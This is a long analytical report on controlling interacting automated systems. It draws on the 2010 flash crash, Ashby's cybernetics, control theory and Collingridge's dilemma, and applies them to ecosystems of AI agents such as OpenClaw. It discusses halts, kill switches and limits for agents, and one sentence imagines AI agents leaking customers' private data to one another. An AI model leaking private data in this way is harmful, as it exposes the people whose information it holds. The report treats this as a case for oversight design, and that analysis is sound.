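# Governing Interacting Automated Systems That Cannot Be Predicted in Advance

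## What does it mean to govern automated systems that cannot be predicted?

Governing an automated system means deciding what it may do without a person approving each step, how fast it may act, when it must stop, and who is liable if it does harm. Usually, someone tests the system, predicts how it will behave, and permits or forbids it accordingly. Prediction becomes difficult when many systems with different owners react to one another, because their combined behavior depends on a mix of systems that no one has designed or tested as a whole. Stock and futures markets have dealt with this problem for longer than most fields, and much of the evidence on how to manage it comes from them. Populations of AI agents are starting to create the same problem elsewhere.

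### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell by nearly 1,000 points, most of it within minutes, and then recovered to close 348 points down. The standard account is a joint report by the staffs of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures trading. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited version.

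An order is an instruction to buy or sell a stated quantity, either at the best price available or only at a stated price or better. A trading venue is an exchange or similar platform that matches orders under one operator's rules. It keeps orders that have not yet been matched, called resting orders, in an order book. Liquidity is the market's capacity to absorb a large order without much change in price. The SEC measured liquidity on the day of the Flash Crash by the depth of resting orders in the book, according to *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash* (2020) from SIFMA, the US securities industry's trade association.

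The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index and trades only at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Investors were already nervous about Greek debt, and by 2:30 p.m. Eastern time the buy orders waiting in the E-mini book had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 a mutual fund company, Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it held. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It finished in about twenty minutes, whereas the same company had once needed more than five hours to sell that many contracts using manual trading and algorithms that took price into account.

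High-frequency traders, whose programs trade very fast and avoid holding much, probably bought the first contracts. They built up about 3,300, then sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44. There were too few outside buyers, and the fast traders began passing contracts to one another. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. These trades counted as volume, and the selling program sold faster as volume rose. Such feedback, in which a process's effects drive it further, can turn a modest push into a large movement. By 2:45:28 the price had fallen more than 5% in four and a half minutes, and less than 1% of the morning's buy orders remained.

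At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the CME, called Stop Logic, paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. As Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash*, many traders leave stop orders, which turn into sales when the price falls to a set level. When few buy orders are waiting, one such sale can set off the next. Stop Logic triggers when such a cascade would carry the price outside a preset range, which for the E-mini was six index points in either direction. The exchange then stops matching trades but still lets traders enter, change and cancel orders, and it reopens with the same kind of auction that starts each trading day. Trading resumed at 2:45:33, prices steadied, and by 3:08 the E-mini was back near its earlier level.

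Individual shares were hit harder. Many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved too far. Each pause was a sensible precaution for the firm that used it, but together the pauses drained the order books of particular companies just as the futures recovered. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in a separate paper also titled *The Flash Crash*, cite the consulting company Accenture, whose shares fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and were back at $39.51 by 2:50. Over 20,000 trades went through at prices 60% or more away from those of 2:40, and the exchanges cancelled them after the close. The market-wide trading halts then in force were never triggered.

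### The dispute over causes

The staff report emphasized the large sale, which a program carried out without regard to price in a market already under stress. Waddell & Reed disagreed. In a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, the company said it was one of about 250 firms trading the contract at the time and that the E-mini had rallied during its trade. The regulators' figures partly support this account. The program sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and the remaining 40,000 or so in the six minutes after it, while prices were climbing. The size of the sale therefore cannot fully explain the crash, and the state of the order book and the reactions of other traders mattered at least as much.

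Kirilenko and colleagues studied those reactions in the records of more than 15,000 trading accounts, covering 6 May and the three days before. They classed the 16 most active intermediaries as high-frequency traders and found that the relation between these traders' holdings and the price did not change significantly as the market fell. The high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, while on the afternoon of the crash long-term sellers sold roughly 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. No malfunction is needed to explain the crash, since the programs traded on 6 May as they had on 3 May, and that was far too little to absorb the selling.

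Five years later, the CFTC (2015) charged a different suspect, the London trader Navinder Singh Sarao, with spoofing, which means placing orders one intends to cancel so that others see buying or selling interest that does not exist. According to the complaint, Sarao's software kept four to six very large sell orders in the E-mini book, a few price levels away from where they might trade, and on 6 May it applied close to $200 million of selling pressure for over two hours before the plunge. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in November 2016. In a settlement that the CFTC (2016) submitted to the court, he admitted manipulating the price on at least 12 days, including the day of the crash. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reported that he was sentenced to a year of home detention.

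Sarao's plea is good evidence of what he did and intended, but weak evidence that his orders caused the crash, because he was in no position to know that. Aldrich and colleagues used millisecond order-book data and found a build-up of sell orders consistent with his spoofing. They also found little or no relation between orders as far from the current price as his and later price movements, and they judged it highly unlikely that he caused the crash. They could not rule out that some trading programs were monitoring those distant orders and withdrew because of them.

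It is uncertain how much even the five-second pause helped. The staff report treated it as a success because selling pressure eased and buyers returned. But Aldrich and colleagues noticed that a public feed of share trades had become increasingly delayed as prices dropped, and that the late trades started to carry a "delayed" label at about the time the market began to recover. Traders may have returned because they could trust their data again. The regulators did not think data delays were the main cause of the crash, and the pause may have been necessary for the recovery but not sufficient. Because the crash happened only once, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the pause, nobody can separate its effect from that of the labels.

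### Why tests of the parts do not reveal the whole

The selling program would probably have passed a test run on it alone against records of ordinary trading, and so would a high-frequency program that kept its holdings small. The danger lay in the loop between them, as a crude calculation shows. If V contracts trade in one minute, the selling program sells 0.09V in the next. If fast traders then pass each of those contracts among themselves k times, the sale adds 0.09(1 + k)V to that next minute's volume. When k is below about ten, each round of extra volume is smaller than the last and the effect fades. Above that, each round is larger and the selling keeps growing. Testing one program cannot reveal k, because k depends on who else is trading, how much they already hold and how many outside buyers are waiting. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* likens modern markets to a nuclear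 power plant, "both interactively complex and tightly coupled", meaning that the parts affect one another in ways that are hard to foresee and there is little slack in which to intervene.

A simulation of the whole market would do better, if anyone could build one. Aldrich and colleagues point out that analysts have no access to the specifications of the programs active on 6 May and cannot reproduce what the human traders were doing, so even that past event cannot be run again. Full information would not remove the problem. When each participant's next move depends on the others' last moves, there is often no formula for the outcome, and one has to work through the steps in order. A small difference at the start can also lead to a very different outcome. Aldrich and colleagues offer one reading in which any of millions of market actions that day could have triggered the fall in prices. Simulating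 such a system faithfully takes about as much work as running it, and in practice the system usually runs in full for the first time when it is live.

### From trading programs to AI agents

The selling program of 2010 followed a rule that fits in one sentence. An AI agent is harder to describe. It is software built on an AI model that plans, acts through tools and adjusts to the results with little human direction. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out, and the outcome goes back to the model for the next step. Many such agents with different owners, trading, negotiating or otherwise acting on one another, make up an agent ecosystem. Reid and colleagues argue that failures in an ecosystem cannot be reduced to failures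 of single agents, and that governance should therefore address the interacting system. They add that an operator can run many copies of one agent, which may all repeat the same flaw at once, a hazard with no close parallel in a human workforce.

Such ecosystems were still sparse in mid-2026. The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted rarely connected agents to one another on purpose and kept customer-facing ones to narrow tasks. But agents working for different employees could already interact through shared documents, calendars and code, and consumers' own agents had begun to use company services. There is therefore little direct evidence about large populations of agents, and the argument has to rely more on the market record than one would like.

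### Three kinds of missing foresight

"Unpredictable" can mean several things, and a safeguard that copes with one may fail under another. Whoever sets the rules, be it a regulator, an exchange or the owner of a platform, may lack:

- a forecast of the exact course, meaning who will do what, and when;
- a forecast of the statistics, meaning how often bad outcomes occur and how large they are;
- a list of possible harms, meaning what kinds of bad outcome there are to look for.

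A fire insurer can't predict which houses will burn, but it knows roughly how many will, and it knows that the hazard is fire. The risks in the 2010 markets were less well understood. The simulation by Aldrich and colleagues relates the chance of another flash crash to the ratio of fast traders who use up liquidity to slower, long-term ones. This is a kind of statistical forecast, but it is built around an event they call unique in the history of American equity markets. Only some of the possible harms had been anticipated. The CME had foreseen cascading stop orders and built Stop Logic to counter them, but some trading firms told regulators they had feared a cataclysm that they did not yet know about and that their strategies were not designed to handle.

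Each gap listed is worse than the one before. A rule-maker who could predict a system's exact course would also know what harms it would cause. Sound statistics require knowing which events to count, so a rule-maker who cannot list the possible harms does not know what to measure.

### What each family of measures can do without

Seven kinds of measures recur in markets and in proposals for AI agents. None requires predicting exactly what the systems will do, but they differ in how much they require the other two kinds of prediction.

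| Family | Forecast of the statistics | List of harms | What it needs instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halts: circuit breakers, which stop or slow activity when a measured quantity crosses a threshold, and kill switches, which stop one participant | Helps in setting the threshold | Needed in part | A measure of trouble that moves early enough |
| Delays: short waits before actions take effect | Not needed | Needed in part: the harm must come from speed | Someone, or some program, able to use the extra time |
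| Limits: caps on the size, rate or total of each participant's actions | Helps in setting the cap | Needed, to choose what to cap | A point that every action must pass through |
| Reversal: cancelling actions or offsetting their effects | Not needed | Not needed in advance | Good records, and effects that are still reversible |
| Trials: restricted tests and release in steps | Not needed; trials help to produce it | Not needed for harms that appear at small scale | Trial conditions close to those of full use |
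| Provisional rules: rules with an expiry or review date | Not needed at the start | Not needed at the start | New evidence before the date, and power to act on it |
| Liability: making a responsible party pay afterwards | Not needed by the rule-maker | Not needed by the rule-maker | A traceable cause, and a party able to pay |

Stop Logic could halt trading without a theory of what caused the crash, and it would have triggered in the same way whether the cause was Waddell & Reed, Sarao or the fast traders. But it required a number to watch and some idea of how much that number ordinarily moved, since six points was only a little over half a percent of the index and a much tighter range would have stopped trading on quiet days. It also could not detect harm that didn't move the price. For example, a price-based breaker would not trip if a group of AI agents began leaking their customers'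 private data to one another.

Measures are often combined. In June 2010 the SEC approved a new rule that paused trading in a single stock for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes, but only as a pilot that ran to December. The regulators did not have to be sure of the threshold because they had set a date by which to reconsider it.

The private pauses of 6 May show the risk of adding safeguards one firm at a time. According to the staff report, one participant's withdrawal may hardly affect a market, but many withdrawing together can cause a liquidity crisis. Each safeguard adds another automatic reaction, and testing it in isolation, like testing a trading program in isolation, misses how it interacts with other systems.

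Liability requires the least foresight from the rule-maker because it leaves the people who run the systems to anticipate harm, though they may be no better at it. Aldrich and colleagues argue that even if the crash would not have happened without Sarao's orders, neither he nor anyone else in the market could have foreseen that effect. The threat of having to pay for such a harm might make a trader more careful in general, but he still could not have known which order to hold back.

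## Can a system be controlled without being predicted?

None of the safeguards described so far relies on an exact forecast. Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, explains in general terms how they can work without one. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, the British psychiatrist Ashby (1956) sets an exercise about a butler who expects one of three dinner guests but does not know which. Mr. A drinks only sherry or wine, Mrs. B only gin or brandy, and Mr. C only red wine, brandy or sherry. The cellar holds whisky, gin and sherry. The butler is ready for any of them, since sherry suits both men and gin suits Mrs. B. He needs a list of the possible guests, a suitable bottle for each, and a look at the guest before he pours, but he does not need to predict who will come.

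### The law of requisite variety

Ashby calls the number of distinguishable possibilities in a set its variety. The butler's guests have a variety of three. Taking the base-2 logarithm of this number gives the variety in bits, so a pack of 52 cards has 5.7 bits. Variety depends on what the observer can distinguish. A signalling post with two arms, each with eight positions, can form 64 combinations, but a distant observer who cannot tell the arms apart can distinguish only 36. Similarly, a supervisor who cannot tell two kinds of behavior apart cannot respond to them differently.

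In this theory, a regulator is any person, device or organization that counters disturbances to keep some outcome within acceptable bounds. Ashby treats regulation as a game played on a table, where each row is a disturbance, each column is a response, and each cell holds the resulting outcome. The regulator observes the disturbance, then picks a column. Ashby assumes that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so if the regulator always responded in the same way, every disturbance would produce a different outcome.

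Suppose a table has a row for each of nine disturbances and a column for each of three responses. An outcome can appear only once in each column, so it can account for at most three disturbances. However well the regulator chooses, at least 9/3 = 3 different outcomes remain. In general, r disturbances met by c responses leave at least r/c outcomes. This is the law of requisite variety. It follows from how the table can be filled in, so no new device can get around it.

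For example, take a dealer who faces sales of one to nine lots and can buy none, one or two of them:

| Lots for sale | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dealer buys | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Left over | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The dealer has cut nine outcomes to three, the minimum. But the law concerns only the number of outcomes, not how bad they are, and seven unsold lots may still be a disaster. It also doesn't guarantee that the regulator can reach the minimum. In the nine-by-three table of letters that Ashby uses to explain the law, even the best play leaves five outcomes.

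Measured in bits, the variety of the outcomes is at least the variety of the disturbances minus that of the responses. Here the minimum is 3.17 − 1.58, or about 1.58 bits, which again means three outcomes.

Counting gives a daily disturbance the same weight as one that comes once in a century. Ashby therefore also states the law in terms of entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable, which depends on how often each value occurs. Let H(D), H(R) and H(E) be the entropies of the disturbance, the response and the outcome. A vertical bar means "given", so H(R|D) is the uncertainty that remains about the response when one knows the disturbance. The assumption about columns becomes H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R): for a given response, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. Then

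H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R) ≤ H(R) + H(E|R) ≤ H(R) + H(E).

The two expressions joined by the equals sign both give the uncertainty about D and R together. The last step holds because knowing R cannot, on average, make E more uncertain. Rearranging gives H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R). The bound is lowest when the regulator always gives the same response to the same disturbance, because H(R|D) is then zero, leaving H(D) − H(R).

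The entropy version can hide rare disasters. With nine equally frequent disturbances and three responses, the lowest possible bound is 1.58 bits. If one disturbance makes up 92% of cases and the other eight 1% each, the bound drops to about 0.16 bits, which looks like nearly complete control. Yet at least three different outcomes will occur sooner or later. The frequencies may also shift, particularly when agents learn which disturbances a regulator handles badly. A rule-maker needs to know how often each disturbance occurs to use the entropy version, but needs only a list of disturbances to use the counting version. Neither version requires knowing which disturbance will come next.

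The law matters most when one overseer faces many actors. In another of Ashby's exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can vary its movements by a million bits a day. His ten signallers each send him 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at two bits a letter. Together they deliver 576,000 bits a day, less than 6% of what full regulation would require. The general needs more signallers or an enemy that varies less, and reorganizing the headquarters would not help.

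### Acting on error

Many regulators get no warning of a disturbance before it affects the system. A thermostat on a water bath can't detect a cold flask until the flask is in the water and the temperature has begun to drop. Ashby calls such a regulator error-controlled, because it responds to the deviation and not to its cause. This makes it useful when nobody can list the causes. The same thermometer and heater can deal with a flask, a draught, an open door, or other sources of cold that the designer never thought of.

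For the same reason, an error-controlled regulator can never be perfect. The thermostat gets information about the outside world only through the temperature of the water. The steadier it keeps that temperature, the less information it gets, and if it kept the temperature exactly constant, it would have nothing to act on. Ashby explains that small errors give the regulator the information it needs to prevent large ones.

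Controlling a system by correcting problems as they appear, without predicting them, works only if harm builds gradually. An animal can become quite dehydrated and still reach water before it dies. But when someone publishes a private file, there is no smaller, earlier leak to correct.

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, call error control, which responds only after an error has occurred, a "primitive and demonstrably inferior method of regulation" and contrast it with acting on causes. A cow uses both methods to regulate its temperature. A center in its brain raises heat production when its blood cools, but this serves only as a reserve. When ice-cold air blows past the cow, nerves in its skin detect the cold, and its blood temperature rises without falling first.

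Stop Logic, the CME's safeguard, also acted partly on causes, because it responded to where waiting stop orders would move the price. This is a forecast, but it covers only the next moment and uses information the exchange already holds.

### Must a good regulator contain a model?

A regulator that acts on a cause must in some way be built around that cause's effects. The title of Conant and Ashby's paper turns this into a general requirement that every good regulator be a model of its system. If that is true, and if being a model means making predictions, then control requires prediction after all.

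Their theorem is narrower. They call a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, and they prove that the simplest optimal regulator maps each state of the system to one action.

The proof starts with a regulator that sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same state, with different outcomes. If it more often took the action whose outcome was more likely, the outcomes would be less evenly spread and their entropy would be lower, so the regulator was not optimal. In an optimal regulator, all the actions taken in a given state must lead to the same outcome. All but one of them can be dropped without changing the outcome, which leaves one action for each state.

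Conant and Ashby concede that other regulators may do equally well without being models, and describe these as "unnecessarily complex". They also require very little of a model. The rule "heat below 36 degrees, otherwise don't" counts as one because it maps states to actions, even though it doesn't forecast tomorrow's temperature. Their measure of success is low entropy in the outcomes, so a regulator that reliably crashed the market every day would get a perfect score even though the outcome is bad.

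The blog post *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2023) calls the claim that a good regulator must model its system "simply false" if modeling has its usual meaning of reconstructing a system's variables or structure from partial information. An optimal regulator without unnecessary noise is equivalent to one that first works out the system's state and then chooses an action, but the proof does not show that the regulator takes these steps internally. *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (Thobani) argues that the definition of a model leaves out prediction: a real model makes predictions about the system that an agent can use. The theorem also covers regulators that make no predictions, so it cannot show that prediction is necessary.

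Some writers nevertheless accept the title's claim as stated. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats the conclusion that making a model is necessary, and *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) accepts it in an argument about machine consciousness.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a version of the theorem that applies to every good regulator, but they change what "having a model" means. They call a regulator good if it and its environment have a set of acceptable joint states that they never leave once they are in it. An observer can take each state of the regulator, list the environment states that go with it in that set, and treat the list as what the regulator "believes". These beliefs then change consistently as new readings arrive. However, the model may be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so its supposed belief never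 changes. Virgo and colleagues reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that a designer should always begin by building a model, and the doorstop example supports them.

Control engineering has a stronger result, the internal model principle. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) summarizes it, perfect regulation against a class of disturbances requires a controller that contains a copy of the process producing them. Suppose a heater's output is proportional to how far the water is below its target temperature. In a steady draught, the heater can keep the water near the target but never exactly on it, because at the target the heater would be off. An engineer can close the gap by adding a component that sums past errors and can keep the heat on when the current error is zero. That sum acts as a built-in copy of the steady draught. A rule-maker who can accept a small remaining error does not need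 such a copy.

Controlling a system does not, in general, require predicting its course, but whoever builds the regulator must know which way its responses will push the system. A thermostat wired backwards heats water that is already too hot. Similarly, when trading firms paused their own trading during the Flash Crash, they pushed the market as a whole in the wrong direction.

### The cost of delay

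The builder must also know roughly how strong a response should be, and that depends on how quickly it comes. Let x(t) be the deviation from the target at step t, and let the regulator correct it according to

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−d).

Here k is the strength of the correction and d is the age of the reading, in steps. With no delay, each step multiplies the deviation by 1 − k, so the deviation shrinks toward zero if k is between 0 and 2. If k is negative, the regulator pushes the wrong way. If k is above 2, each correction overshoots by more than the deviation it was meant to remove.

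*The asymptotic stability of $x_{n+1}-x_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0$* (Matsunaga, 1999) gives the general condition and credits it to Levin and May and to Kuruklis. In this report's notation, the deviation dies away only if k is above 0 and below 2cos(dπ/(2d+1)). That upper limit is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one step, about 0.62 with two steps and about 0.15 with ten.

The table shows what happens to a deviation of 1 when k = 1, if the deviation was also 1 in the steps before the correction began:

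| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One step | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Two steps | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The correction works at once if the reading is fresh. It causes endless swings if the reading is one step old, and growing swings if the reading is two steps old. A slower regulator must therefore correct more gently, so it also takes longer to remove a deviation.

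Gentle correction may be enough for a disturbance that stays the same size, but not for one that amplifies itself. If a disturbance doubles every ten seconds, a regulator that responds after five seconds faces one that is 1.4 times its original size. After five minutes, or 30 doublings, it would be more than a billion times its original size. In practice, growth stops long before that because the order book or bank account is empty.

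One can add this growth to the equation by letting the deviation double at every step:

x(t+1) = 2x(t) − k·x(t−d).

With a fresh reading, any k between 1 and 3 brings the deviation down. If the reading is one step old, k must be above 1 to outpace the growth and below 1 to prevent growing swings, so no value works. If each step lasts ten seconds, a regulator using readings ten seconds old cannot control the disturbance by this rule, however strongly it responds.

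A regulator can make up for a late response by predicting. If it knows the growth rate and has a record of its own recent corrections, it can use an old reading to calculate the present deviation and respond to that. Errors in the growth rate matter more the older the reading is. A regulator that responds early enough can do without a forecast.

### Reducing the variety the regulator faces

Regulators don't have to treat the variety of disturbances as fixed. Ashby observes that prediction depends on constraint, meaning that fewer things happen than one could imagine. An anti-aircraft gunner can aim ahead of a plane only because the plane cannot jump from one point in the sky to another. Ashby argues that discovering such a constraint can make an impossible task possible for a regulator of fixed capacity. A rule-maker with authority over a system can also impose constraints.

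Limits are the simplest way to control a system without predicting it. If a rule caps sales at two lots, a dealer who can buy two lots can cover every sale. A halt goes further and stops all new trades for a time, although traders who expect one may change what they do beforehand.

Standardizing acts on a system's state. Ashby imagines many identical machines that start in different states and receive the same sequence of inputs. Some may reach the same state, and those that do stay together from then on. The variety of states among the machines therefore cannot rise, and it usually falls. An experimenter can use this to prepare a complicated machine by running it through the same routine every morning. The longer the routine, the more likely the machine is to end in a standard state, even if the experimenter cannot say which state that is.

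An operator could do something similar with software agents by restarting them all from one saved configuration. But identical agents with identical inputs will also make the same mistakes, which is the hazard Reid and colleagues saw in running many copies of one agent.

A buffer can reduce variety too. A tortoise's shell lets many different bites and blows have almost no effect, without any response from the tortoise. In the table, a buffer allows the same outcome to appear more than once in a column. If an outcome can appear three times in each of three columns, all nine disturbances can lead to it, and the minimum number of outcomes falls from three to one.

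### What feedback needs instead of a forecast

A feedback regulator needs a signal that separates acceptable states from unacceptable ones, and somebody must first decide which states are acceptable. The signal can be very crude. Ashby describes a regulator that receives only "good" or "bad". It keeps changing the system more or less at random while the signal is bad, and stops when the signal turns good. The system can therefore come to rest only in an acceptable state, even though nobody knows how it got there.

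Such a search is slow when each attempt is unlikely to succeed. It takes two attempts on average if the chance of success is one in two, but a thousand if the chance is one in a thousand, and every failed attempt has real effects. A signal that also shows how bad things are, and changes while they are only slightly bad, avoids most of those failures.

The response must also be faster than the harm. Ashby's example is a mouse that reaches its hole before the cat's claws strike. Response time runs from the start of the disturbance until the response takes effect, so it includes noticing the problem, deciding what to do and delivering the instruction. A committee that meets weekly may cope with a problem that doubles every few months, but to handle one that doubles every ten seconds, it must already have authorized a person or program to act in its place.

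Finally, there must be a safe state to return to. A water bath can cool for a while with its heater off, and a futures market can pause trading for five seconds, but an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. Whether an AI agent can stop safely depends on what it is doing. If someone stops it after it has accepted a customer's payment but before it has ordered the goods, the customer has paid and will receive nothing. Whoever builds the off switch therefore has to decide beforehand which tasks the agent should finish before stopping, and who takes over the rest.

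## When is it too early, and when too late, to set rules?

Someone has to build an off switch before trouble starts, when there may be little sign that anyone will need it. The British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) and called it the dilemma of control. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", as quoted in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018).

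Croy (1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the lead in gasoline. Now that the harms are obvious, the changes are hard to make.

### How a technology becomes entrenched

Collingridge used the term "entrenchment" for this growing resistance to change. It comes mainly from interdependence, because people build other technologies around a technology and then cannot change it without changing those too. For example, fuel stations, suburbs and delivery firms depend on cars.

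Forecasts can add to the problem. Collingridge described a "hedging circle" in electricity planning. Planners expected demand to grow and built spare capacity. Consumers adjusted to the plentiful supply by using more electricity, which made the forecast seem correct. Because the planners considered mainly the harm a shortage would cause, they thought it safer to be wrong about large power stations than about small local ones or better insulation.

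Competition has a similar effect when rivals all assume the same future, because they perfect one design and stop exploring others. Experts who work for the industry tend to defend its commitments. Large units with long lead times and specialized infrastructure save money while the plan is right, but are slow and expensive to change when it is wrong.

Politics can also make rules harder to set later. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, observes that an innovation's benefits tend to be immediate and go to identifiable people, while its harms tend to be delayed and spread across many people. By the time regulators understand the harms, many businesses and users have an interest in keeping things as they are.

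The same article argues that the dilemma is less of an obstacle than it sounds. New technologies often do damage in familiar ways. Regulators understood exhaust gases, so they could clean up cars after millions were on the road, and acting late worked because the environment could recover. Aviation and nuclear power had less familiar risks, but a fairly small number of competent organizations ran them and could build in precautions. According to the article, the hardest cases are likely to be diffuse, loosely defined capabilities and risks that depend on how people respond to an innovation. AI agents fit both descriptions, although some of their potential harms, such as fraud and leaks of private data, are familiar.

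### Collingridge's answer and its critics

Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct rather than rely on better forecasts, which he did not think would solve the problem. A mistake in such a decision does little damage before it is discovered, and people can both discover it and undo the damage quickly and cheaply. He also recommended keeping several technical options open, favoring many small units over a few large ones, and choosing low fixed costs when nobody knows what a correction would cost. Ashby's thermostat also corrects errors after they occur instead of predicting them.

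Croy objects that this ability to correct mistakes costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some forecast. In 1908, for example, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars. Mistakes are certain, but they may be rare or trivial, in which case the money is wasted. Collingridge argued in defense that one can judge a system's flexibility without knowing how it will interact with its surroundings. Croy replies that people develop technologies to gain more than they spend, not for flexibility itself, and that whether flexibility helps with that depends on the surroundings.

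Genus and Stirling are more sympathetic. They complain that many writers cite the dilemma but ignore Collingridge's remedies, which they summarize as inclusion, openness, diversity, incrementalism, flexibility and reversibility. But they find gaps in the remedies. Collingridge wanted affected people to take part in decisions, but did not explain how to identify them in advance or give them influence over more powerful interests. His preference for small steps is also hard to reconcile with problems such as climate change that need large, urgent action.

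The gap over affected people matters for agents because someone whose landlord, bank or employer uses an agent may suffer from its mistakes without having chosen to use one.

### What reversibility is worth

A small calculation shows how much of a forecast Croy's objection really requires. Suppose a company is considering a new kind of agent. With probability 0.8 the agent is harmless and yields 10, and with probability 0.2 it causes a loss of 30. If the company cannot withdraw the agent once it is out, deploying it is worth

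0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2.

Now suppose that a trial costs 1, reveals which case is true, and limits the loss to 3. Running the trial first, and deploying fully only if the agent proves harmless, is worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 3 − 1 = 6.4.

The agent is no safer than before. The extra 4.4 comes from being able to stop. The company may not know that the chance of harm is 20%, so the table repeats the calculation for other values:

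| Chance of harm | Deploy irreversibly | Trial first |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6 | 8.9 |
| 5% | 8.0 | 8.4 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 6.4 |
| 50% | −10.0 | 2.5 |
| 70% | −18.0 | −0.1 |

The trial is the best choice when the chance of harm is between about 4% and 69%. Below that range the company should deploy at once, and above it the company should drop the idea. So the company needs only a very rough estimate of the probability. But Croy has a point about severity. At a 20% chance of harm, the trial is worth running only if the full loss would exceed 8, and a company that has no idea how bad the harm could be can't tell whether it would.

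The result also depends on how reliably the trial catches harmful agents. If it catches them only half the time, and the company loses the full 30 whenever it misses one, the trial's value falls from 6.4 to 3.7. The trial is worse than deploying at once if it catches fewer than about 19% of them. Entrenchment also lowers the trial's value, from 6.4 to 3 if customers come to rely on the agent during the trial and withdrawing it therefore costs 20 instead of 3.

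The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) studied a related question, which was when to develop a natural area if development is permanent and its consequences are uncertain. They showed that a planner who expects to learn more, but decides as if no new information will come, understates the case for waiting. The correction is known as quasi-option value. In the example, if the truth about the agent would come out by itself within a year, waiting would be worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, minus any losses from the delay. Arrow and Fisher's analysis still allows irreversible action. Irreversibility lowers the expected benefits, which are then weighed against the costs as usual.

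Their argument assumes that information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) distinguishes this from cases where only development produces the information. A biologist can study a forest's medicinal plants without felling the trees, but an oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil. When people can learn only by developing, the case for a little development is stronger, and how much they need depends on how quickly they learn from it.

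Agents resemble both cases. Researchers can find a security flaw in an agent before anyone uses it. But the combined behavior of many agents with different owners appears only when they run together, so rule-makers would learn little about it under a complete ban.

Arrow and Fisher's argument favors delaying an irreversible deployment, but it doesn't favor delaying a rule while deployment continues. The OECD chapter *Quasi-option value* makes this point about global warming. Postponing action avoids unrecoverable spending, but the warming continues in the meantime and may also be irreversible.

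### The spread of personal agents

OpenClaw shows how quickly the time between too early and too late can pass. It is open-source software, which anyone may copy and change, that runs an AI agent on the user's own computer. According to the United Nations University's *The Lobster in the Machine*, it first appeared in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. It runs continuously in the background and can read files, send emails and operate the browser while the user sleeps. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, it collected 60,000 stars in 72 hours.

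Stars are public bookmarks, so they measure interest, not use. Agent counts can also overstate activity. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reported that Moltbook, a social network where only agents could post, claimed 1.5 million agents five days after work on it began. They had posted about 124,000 times, or once for every twelve agents, so most had probably done nothing. The number of people working on OpenClaw is better evidence of its spread. In a talk summarized by The AI Corner newsletter, OpenClaw's founder said more than 18,000 people had reported a problem or proposed a change within eight months.

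OpenClaw does not fully fit Collingridge's dilemma, which assumes that harms stay hidden until it is too late to act. Some of the danger was plain early on, but no one had the power to act on it. Platformer was already describing OpenClaw as unsafe for people without serious technical expertise when it had only just taken its present name. Reid and colleagues explain that an employee normally has to clear a new agent with the company's risk and compliance staff, whereas consumers approve their own use. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) questions the dilemma's assumptions about time, knowledge and power, and of these the assumption about knowledge fits OpenClaw least well.

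### Which parts are already hard to change?

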